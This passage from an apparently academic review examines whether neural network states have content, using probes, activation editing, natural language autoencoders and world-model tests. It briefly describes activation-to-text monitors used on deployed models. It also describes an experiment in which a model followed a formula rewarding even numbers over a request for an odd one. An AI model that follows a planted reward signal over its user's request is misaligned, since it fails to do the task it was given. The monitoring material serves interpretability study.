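Even when the mapping is agreed, the problem that the mirror clause raised for the vacuum cleaner remains. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a network departs from a simple circuit on one input, a second circuit with that exception built in fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network made no error.

One answer appeals to simplicity again. A rule that lists past mistakes as exceptions is longer, and the list can't be used to predict which inputs the network will get wrong next. This argument works well against arbitrary exceptions, but a rival rule can be nearly as simple as the original.

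Othello-GPT may be an example. Suppose that it makes extra illegal moves after a pass because it reverses "mine" and "theirs". We could say that its state for a disc means "belongs to the player to move" and is wrong in these cases, or that it means "belongs to the player who would be moving if nobody had ever passed" and is right. The second content is only slightly more complicated and needs no list of exceptions.

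The network's other predictions help decide between the two contents. Even after a pass, nearly all of its predicted moves are legal. It would probably do much worse if its states just followed the alternation of turns. The second content would therefore need its own long list of exceptions to fit all the evidence, so the first is the better choice. If nearly all the predictions after a pass had been illegal, the second would have been at least as good.

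The other answer, which Geiger and colleagues associate with the philosopher Cameron Buckner, is based on how the system responds to its mistakes. If the wider system treats a wrong response as an error and tends to correct it, the simple rule describes what the system is moving towards. Suppose the vacuum cleaner estimates its position as three metres too far into the room, bumps into the mirror and then corrects the estimate. The correction supports the content "position" over "position, except in front of mirrors". The standard of error then comes from the robot's own behaviour and not just from our preference for short rules.

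Buckner's answer is harder to apply to a network that has stopped learning. Training adjusted Othello-GPT to improve its predictions, which pushed it towards legal moves, but nothing corrects it afterwards. The answer would then have to appeal to past training, which brings it close to Shea's view that history determines what counts as success. A language model that rewrites its code after a failed test does correct its own output while in use, but we would need further evidence that it also corrects the internal state that led to the mistake.

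### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers studying large language models often have no particular algorithm or content in mind, so they need a way to generate candidates. One approach is to train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic did this with two copies of the model under study.

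1. They recorded the activations h at one point in a text.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, received h in place of a word and wrote a description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, received only the description and produced an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusted the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that made this possible.

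They measured success by the share of the variation in the activations that the pair recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average pattern of activations. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text.

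To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. They also compared the descriptions with the texts the model was reading. Many specific claims were false, although most were related to the subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several points in a text.

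The strongest evidence comes from editing the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added it at a suitable strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

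That edit might only have made the model more likely to write words from the new description. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often than after random changes. The edited words didn't name the answer, so this result is more direct evidence for the content. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the model's behaviour in this setting.

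### Fluent descriptions and their rivals

A good description of the text a model is reading may reveal little about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that methods for describing activations in natural language could pass existing benchmarks without access to the model's internal states. To show that a description comes from the activations, researchers need tests that nobody could pass by reading the text alone.

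Another experiment raises the problem of rival mappings again. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two pairs on the activations of a small language model, one prepared with ordinary summaries and the other with deliberately false ones.

| Preparation | Share of variation recovered | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

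The two verbalisers described the same activations differently, yet the activations could be reconstructed about equally well from either description. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor seems to rely heavily on that word. The reconstructor can also learn which activations a false sentence usually accompanies, so a sentence can be useful to it without being true when read as English. The model was small and the training data limited. For Opus 4.6, the same researchers cite much better figures from Anthropic's study, where 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible.

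Linear methods have less room to invent content. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such method, which uses a single linear map at each layer to list words for the concepts a model is representing. But a list of words can't distinguish "the user is Russian" from "the user is not Russian", which is why Chalmers wants whole propositions.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports Anthropic's assessment that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text is proving workable. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This supports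 using the descriptions to find things worth investigating. A monitor can be useful for this even if many of its details are wrong.

A fluent sentence therefore suggests a content without ruling out its rivals. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions, from well before the model began its answer, in which the user's first language was probably Russian. These led them to look for, and find, the faulty training examples that caused the problem, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

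Even so, at least three contents fit these facts. The state might mean that the user's first language is Russian, that the question is a translation from Russian, or "answer in Russian". The first two would be descriptive and the third directive. Researchers could start to separate them by asking the model, in a setting where it reliably answers in English, which English sounds the user is likely to find difficult. If editing the state changed the answer as we would expect for a Russian speaker, the state would affect more than the language of the answer. To separate the first two, researchers could tell the model that a native English speaker had translated the question from Russian, and check whether its answer about difficult sounds still varied with the state.

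## Are a language model's contents about the world or about text?

If a state in Claude Opus 4.6 means that the user's first language is Russian, the state is about a person. But the model's only information about the user is the text they type. The state might instead be about text, and mean that the conversation resembles others in which Russian words are likely.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this worry about language models in general in a 2020 thought experiment, which Williams takes as his starting point. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place, with replies that resemble the ones B would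 have sent. But when A writes about coconuts, the octopus has no way to connect the signal with coconuts, which it has never come across. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text is in the same position.

One reply is that the octopus has an indirect connection to coconuts, because its states vary with the word and people use the word when coconuts are around. Williams sees a serious difficulty with this reply, because people also write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. Another reply appeals to structure. If the islanders often mention the spring in the same message as the wreck beside it, and seldom with the cliffs at the far end of the island, the octopus could build up something like a map from their messages. This leaves open whether the map would be of the island or only of the messages.

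### Places, dates and colours

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such maps in the Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and for four other sets of places and dates.

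They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On places the probes hadn't been trained on, the score was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For the historical figures, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The probes scored only 0.22 to 0.36 on places within New York City, probably because most of them are obscure. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better than linear ones.

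Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that these scores could mislead if a model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn the average latitude and longitude of each country and produce a plausible world map, even though the model had no information about how the countries are arranged. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.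 They also found individual neurons that track place or time, and used simple interventions to test whether the model used them.

Colour is a harder subject for a system that has never seen anything. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to BERT and two similar language models, then compared the activations with a standard three-dimensional chart of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

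### What word counts already contain

If the octopus can draw a map by counting which places the islanders mention together, a language model could too. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much such counting could achieve. He repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with *static word vectors*, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers summarising which other words occur near it. To represent a name, he averaged the vectors of its words. No network processes the name, and the word "Paris" has the same vector in "Paris, Texas" as in "Paris, France".

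He also used a vector for each Wikipedia article, summarising the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked with. These vectors distinguish the two cities. The table gives results for the 5,984 test places that had such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude, longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km |
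| Static vectors for the Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km |

Much of the world map is therefore available without any processing of the name. This supports Li and colleagues' doubt about whether the maps in language models count as learned. As a rough estimate using Garg's measure of headroom, Llama-2-7B closes almost 80% of the gap to perfect accuracy when the averaged word vectors are the floor, but only about half when the article vectors are. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because Llama has to identify which place a name refers to, while each article vector is already matched to the right place.

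Barenholtz also found that country membership explains most of the scores. Using the average position of a place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, even Llama's probe ordered places poorly, with a correlation of about 0.36 for latitude. Word counts are a good guide to a place's country because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions. They also contain less obvious clues, since the names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to British spellings such as "centred", and the names of places further west to American universities.

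However, one of his results favours the language model. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what was left. This probe ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed whatever the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama's activations contain some geographic detail within countries that static vectors don't account for, even if the usual probe for coordinates makes little use of it. This detail may not extend to a map of the globe, because when he left each continent out of the training data in turn, predictions from every kind of vector, including Llama's, were worse than guessing the average position. That test is much harder than leaving out one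 country, whose neighbours stay in the training data. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, so a larger one might do better.

### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how counting can produce a map. They start from a measure of how strongly two words attract each other in text:

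M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each word occurs overall. The value is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues found that the value for two month names depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. For example, it is about the same for April and May as for October and November.

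They proved that when a pattern of this kind holds, the word vectors that best summarise the counts consist of sine and cosine waves, and that for months the slowest waves have the most weight. Ignoring scale, the first two numbers for month m are:

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

This puts December at (1, 0), March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and September at (0, −1), so the months lie in order around a circle. For places, the slowest waves run side to side and top to bottom across the map, and a weighted sum of a few of them is close to longitude or latitude. Large language models have similar circles and maps in their activations.

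The circle also remains when Karkada and colleagues delete all the counts for pairs of months, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to put the months in order, but words with no season, such as the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", do not work.

Karkada and colleagues model this by supposing that the time of year affects how likely people are to write each word. In their model, how strongly two seasonal words tend to occur together depends only on how far apart their seasons are. Because the seasons shape the word statistics, a state that tracks the statistics also carries information about the time of year, so explaining the state by word statistics doesn't rule out that it reflects the world. On views that require more than information, we still have to find out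 whether tracking the statistics or tracking the time of year helps the language model succeed.

Some networks also learn more than how often words occur together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied networks trained on speech to children, with one kind of token for the surroundings and another for what people said. Early in training, how much a token for the surroundings helped predict the matching word depended on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements no longer followed these counts. The tokens for the surroundings are still symbols in a sequence, though, so Bender and Koller could say that the networks had learned how one set of symbols relates to another.

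### Moving a city

Probing cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have tried editing the maps. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo, a small language model. They used the probe to nudge the activations for the city's name in 80 small steps, either towards the true coordinates or away from them. They then had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in.

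When Chen and colleagues moved activations towards the truth, accuracy rose by 0.0018. When they moved activations away from it, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates added little. This is plausible, but the asymmetry could also come from the size of the changes. Steps towards the true coordinates can go no further than the point where the probe's error is zero, whereas steps away have no limit. If the error is squared, as in one version of the method, each step away is larger than the last. The activations may end up unlike any the model normally produces, and almost any change that large could ruin the answer. In a separate experiment, where a classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer, random changes had no effect, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for the model's own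 answers.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence with a more specific edit, which moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as we would expect if the activations represented location. But the scores changed too little to alter the classifier's answer. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing one disc usually replaced the whole set of predicted moves with the correct new set.

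Even a complete success would not have answered the octopus objection, because the task was to name a country, which word counts predict very well. An edit along the probe's latitude and longitude directions would also change whatever the model encodes about the country.

### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied the positions of objects in short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". Made-up scenes have an advantage over real places like Tokyo, because the model can't have memorised where the cup is. In the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, they found three directions that seemed to correspond to up and down, left and right, and front and back. They then asked the model where the object was, and added one of these directions to its activations just before it answered.

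| Relation added | Answers that named it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

The overall rate was 74.3%. "In front of" and "behind" may be hard to steer because the model doesn't treat front and back as opposites in the way it treats left and right. In the full space of activations, the direction for "behind" was nearly unrelated to the direction for "in front". The two looked like opposites only after Tehenan and colleagues had reduced the space to three dimensions. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several words, but this seems less likely, since "behind" is a single word and did far worse than "in front of".

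The perfect scores could also arise because adding the direction for "above" simply made the model more likely to write "above". The researchers made the edit just before the model answered, and they counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word. They could test this explanation with a question whose answer is a different word. If the model reads that the cup is beside the table, and an edit to "above" leads it to say that a falling cup would land on the table, then the edit has changed more than the model's choice of preposition.

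An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave models harder problems of this general kind. The models had to combine several relations ("A is left of B, B is above C"), track which way someone was facing after a series of turns, or work out a final position after a series of movements. They chose an answer without writing out their reasoning. In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 49% of the relation problems correctly, 28% of the turning problems and 62% of the movement problems.

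Linear probes could partly recover relative and final positions from the middle layers, with an R² of about 0.4, but could not recover at all which direction someone was facing. Replacing middle-layer activations with those for a different position shifted the answers towards that position. The same replacement near the output had little effect, and the probes also did worse there. An and colleagues conclude that the models construct spatial information but integrate it only weakly into their answers.

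The fading is weak evidence for this conclusion, because edits to Othello-GPT's deepest layers also failed even though that network does use its board state. The gap between what the probes could read and how the models answered is stronger evidence. A probe could read final positions from Llama-3-8B about as well as from Qwen, yet Llama answered at most 4% of the English problems correctly. That is so far below chance that the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form, in which case its score is a poor measure of its grasp of space.

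### When an edit changes the reading but not the text

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (October 2026), Zhang and Marin-Llobet reported a clearer separation between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. Nothing in the text marked the schedule. In all ten models they tested, a probe could read how many sentences had passed since the last language switch, with 84% to 96% accuracy.

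The schedule also affected what the models predicted next, so they were using some information about it. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then shifted the activations from one value of the count to another. A full shift changed the probe's reading to the intended value in 94.2% of cases. But changing the model's state from "one sentence since the switch" to "two sentences" had no consistent effect on whether it predicted English or German. The models may store the count they use somewhere else, or in several places at once. The researchers tested only this change for its effect on the text, and only at one layer.

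| Experiment | What the edit changed | What the model had to do | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The coordinates of a city | Name its country | Tiny gain towards the truth, collapse away from it |
| Tehenan and colleagues | The direction of an object | Name the direction | Intended word in 74.3% of cases |
| An and colleagues | A position partway through a problem | Work out the final position | Answers shifted towards the new position |
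| Zhang and Marin-Llobet | Sentences since a change of language | Continue the text | No consistent effect |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Editing the model's state worked best when the edited content was itself the answer, and less reliably, or not at all, when later layers had to combine it with something else. The highest success rates therefore come from the experiment least able to distinguish a state about space from a state about the next word. All these models are also small by current standards, so their failures on multi-step problems are poor evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can represent.

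Larger comparisons show that better internal timelines go with better answers. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on date problems in five languages and measured how close each model's activations for successive years came to forming a straight line. In languages with plenty of training text, this was the strongest predictor of accuracy. In languages with little, such as Hausa, whether the model's software broke dates into awkward pieces mattered more. But a better model could have a straighter timeline and give better answers without using the timeline to produce them.

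### Which match helps the model?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that turns a country into its capital. This is better evidence of use, although adding the vector often had no effect. Even when it worked, the vector could correspond to either a relation between places or a relation between words. The same method worked more reliably for turning verbs into the past tense, which is purely a relation between words. Static word vectors support similar arithmetic. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

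Williams's proposed experiment is aimed at this gap. It compares the effects of fitting a model's activations to the world and to word statistics, so it needs cases where the two differ, such as Reno. Nevada lies east of California, so any map based on which state a city belongs to will put Reno east of Los Angeles, but Reno is further west. If the model relies on real geography at some layer, moving Reno's activations to fit its true longitude should improve performance more than moving them closer to those of other cities in Nevada.

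None of the four editing experiments makes this comparison. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues varied only the fit to real coordinates. They also counted true answers as successes, but on his view probable answers are the right measure for GPT-Neo, because it was trained only to predict text. Barenholtz came close to running the other half of the experiment. He divided Llama's activations into a part that static vectors could predict and a remainder, and found that removing the predictable part cut the R² for latitude and longitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. But he measured the effect on a probe, and Williams's experiment requires measuring the effect on the model's answers.

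The experiment also depends on what we count as "word statistics". Static vectors reflect which words occur near each other, which places Reno with Nevada. But people who compare the longitudes of Reno and Los Angeles probably do so mostly because the answer is surprising, so the most likely sentence about the two cities is also the true one. Similarly, "Sydney" may be the most common city near "Australia", but the most likely word after "The capital of Australia is" is "Canberra". A sceptic who accepts that a model can track every regularity in text, including those involving whole sentences, can explain a success with Reno as easily as a realist can. Williams's experiment can therefore rule out the view that a model relies on simple associations, but not the view that its states are about text in this broader sense.

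### Networks that track a hidden source

To study the broader view, researchers need to know exactly what produced the text. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on sequences from simple machines whose internal states the networks never saw. One of these machines repeatedly prints two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

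Suppose an observer has worked out where each group of three begins, and has just seen its first digit.

| First digit | Next digit | Next two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 00 or 11 |
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 01 or 10 |

The first digit doesn't affect the next one, but it does affect the one after that. A network trained to predict one digit at a time gains nothing at this point by distinguishing the two cases. It could ignore the difference until it predicts the later digit, and look back at the first digit then.

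An ideal observer would keep a probability for each state the machine might be in, and update these probabilities after every digit:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

Here b(s) is the probability that the machine was in state s, and P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that a machine in state s prints x and moves to state s′. Dividing by P(x), the probability of the digit given what the observer knew before, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

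Shai and colleagues calculated these probabilities for many sequences and found that a linear readout could recover them from the networks' activations. For the machine with three steps, the readout also recovered distinctions that made no difference to the next digit, although it needed activations from several layers together. For another machine, the ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the activations.

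This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a record of what usually comes next. The evidence comes from readouts, so it does not show how the networks use the probabilities. It also supports the realist only in part. Whenever different probabilities imply different forecasts, an ideal observer's probabilities are equivalent to a complete forecast of the text to come. The network's state can then be described as being about either the hidden machine or all the digits that might follow, and no experiment on the digits can distinguish these descriptions.

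A network also can't learn from the text what the machine is made of. One machine might choose its random digits by tossing a coin, and another by drawing a red or black card from a well-shuffled pack. If the sequences have the same probabilities, nothing in the data will make networks trained on them differ. In the same way, the octopus could learn that whatever the islanders call "coconuts" grow on whatever they call "palms", and get the whole pattern right, without anything in the pattern identifying coconuts as what the word refers to.

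Theories of content disagree about this case. If structure alone determines content, the network represents a source with a certain pattern, regardless of whether that source is a coin or a pack of cards. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the state's history matters too, so if a coin produced the training data, the state can be about the coin's results, even though a network trained on the cards would be identical. Egan would say that we choose between the descriptions for our own purposes.

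### Images, tools and results

The octopus has access only to the text sent over the cable, but many current models also take images, which can give them information about a scene that nobody has put into words. Such a model might still track only patterns of pixels, but experimenters can now test it with text that conflicts with the scene. They could show it a photograph of a cup under a table, captioned "a cup on a table", and check whether its spatial state matches the photograph or the caption. They could then edit that state to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

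Tools can keep a model's answers current after training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that could search the web might answer correctly without retraining. It would still be relying on text, but on text that people update when the world changes. The model might then have two conflicting states, one from training that pairs Poland with Warsaw and one from the search result that pairs it with Kraków. A correct answer would show that the second state determined the output this time, but not that the first had changed. The model might still answer Warsaw when it could not search.

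When a system acts on things, its success can also be measured in a way that doesn't depend on what people would write. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. When somebody tells it about a spilled drink, it can find a sponge and clean up. Most text associates sponges with kitchens. Suppose that this sponge is in the bathroom, and that training has rewarded the robot for clean floors. An experimenter could edit the robot's state for the sponge's location to match either the kitchen or the bathroom, and see which edit gets the floor clean. If the bathroom edit does, the match between the state and the sponge's actual location explains the success. In this version of Williams's experiment, no regularity in text, however broad, could stand in for the sponge's location, because nobody has written about where this sponge is.

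## Is there one coherent model or a collection of rules of thumb?

A robot could keep track of a sponge without a coherent model of the house. It might have learned hundreds of narrow rules, such as "just after the fridge, turn left for the sink", that work on most days. Sceptics suspect that many supposed world models are "bags of heuristics" like this. If they are right, a state that a probe reads as "at the sink" might only mean that one of these rules applies.

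### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) provided the sceptics' best-known example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, a second from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third from random routes.

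All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. On new trips, 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

But correctly predicting legal next moves can be very weak evidence of a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with an imaginary game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Every column is legal until it is full, so a program that always gives all seven the same probability is right in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't track the board. Two positions may allow the same moves for a long time before they differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two distinct states of such a system, some sequence of moves is legal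 from one but not from the other. The researchers built two tests on this idea.

- The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both. A pair of routes scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
- The *distinction* test takes two routes that differ in where they have got to or where they are going, and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network recognises. Precision is the share of the differences the network treats as real that are real.

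| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network with a perfect street map would score 1 on every measure. The compression scores matter most for content, because a state that represents a street corner should have the same effects however the taxi got there. The test is strict. It counts a network as allowing a turn if the network gives that turn a probability above 1%, so two routes to the same corner fail as a pair if a turn gets 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds. The chess experiment by Balogh and Jelasity found failures without depending on a threshold.

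Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could account for a route. For the network trained on random routes, the map included streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips.

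They then forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
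| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The collapse of the networks trained on efficient routes is strong evidence that they had no general grasp of the streets. The impossible map is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network it came from could still reach its destination when detours were forced on half of its turns. That would be hard to do if it steered by such a map. The drawing procedure assumes that all the routes follow a single fixed street plan, so a few systematic mistakes may be enough to spoil the map.

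Varied training seems to make a large difference. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games did well on both and played almost perfectly despite detours, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently.

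The training objective also affects how coherent a network's world model is. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the Manhattan data to predict several steps ahead. This made a network's internal states more alike when they led to the same future, but it also encouraged illegal shortcuts. Suppose one training route runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E from A also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. When Zhong and colleagues also trained each predicted internal state to match the one the network later reached, the networks took fewer illegal shortcuts and coped better with disturbances. These networks were small, so the result does not show how coherent the largest models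 are.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers and a new colleague asked a similar question about physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

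F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they used an *inductive bias probe*. This tests how a network generalises from a little new information, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

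1. They chose a candidate world model, which specifies what counts as the state of the system. For Newton, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They made up a new task whose answers depended only on that state.
3. They trained the network briefly on 100 examples of the task and recorded its answers for other inputs.
4. They repeated this for 100 tasks, and checked whether inputs in similar states received similar answers and inputs in different states received different ones.

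A network that had organised its information around Newton's quantities should generalise according to those quantities. But this network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly identical states.

The researchers also trained the network further to predict the strength of the force. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when it was run on the predictions of a simple method with access to the true states, so the search could find that law.

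In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. However, the researchers never told the models that the numbers were forces, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

A network that has not learned Newton's model may still have learned a different one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the original network represented even position poorly. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's codes for these symbols with an R² of only 0.86.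 The network could hardly compute an inverse-square law without reliable distances.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added to make the networks more robust. They then varied how many past positions the networks could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
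| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while the one given only two positions seems to work out the force. The network with the longer history made better predictions, so the task itself does not favour Newton's quantities.

This weakens the inference from "no Newtonian force" to "no coherent model". A state that represents the length of an ellipse has definite content and can be wrong. But Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so they did not show that the networks use these quantities. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and was much easier to recover than in the 2025 study. No one has yet given a better explanation of the original network's behaviour than Vafa and colleagues' explanation that it relied on piecemeal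 rules.

### Narrow rules inside Othello-GPT

These studies infer rules of thumb from behaviour, but researchers have found some inside Othello-GPT. In 2024, a group of students published a blog post arguing that the network works out the board with many local rules. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes their findings. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. This is right when the move traps the discs on B4 and C4 against the player's own disc on D4, but it can be wrong when the move was legal because it trapped discs along a different line. Some of the rules contradict each other, and the network gets the board right by combining many of them.

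*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested how common such neurons are. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a *decision tree*, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of the neuron's activation. Each prediction used at most four questions about the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%.

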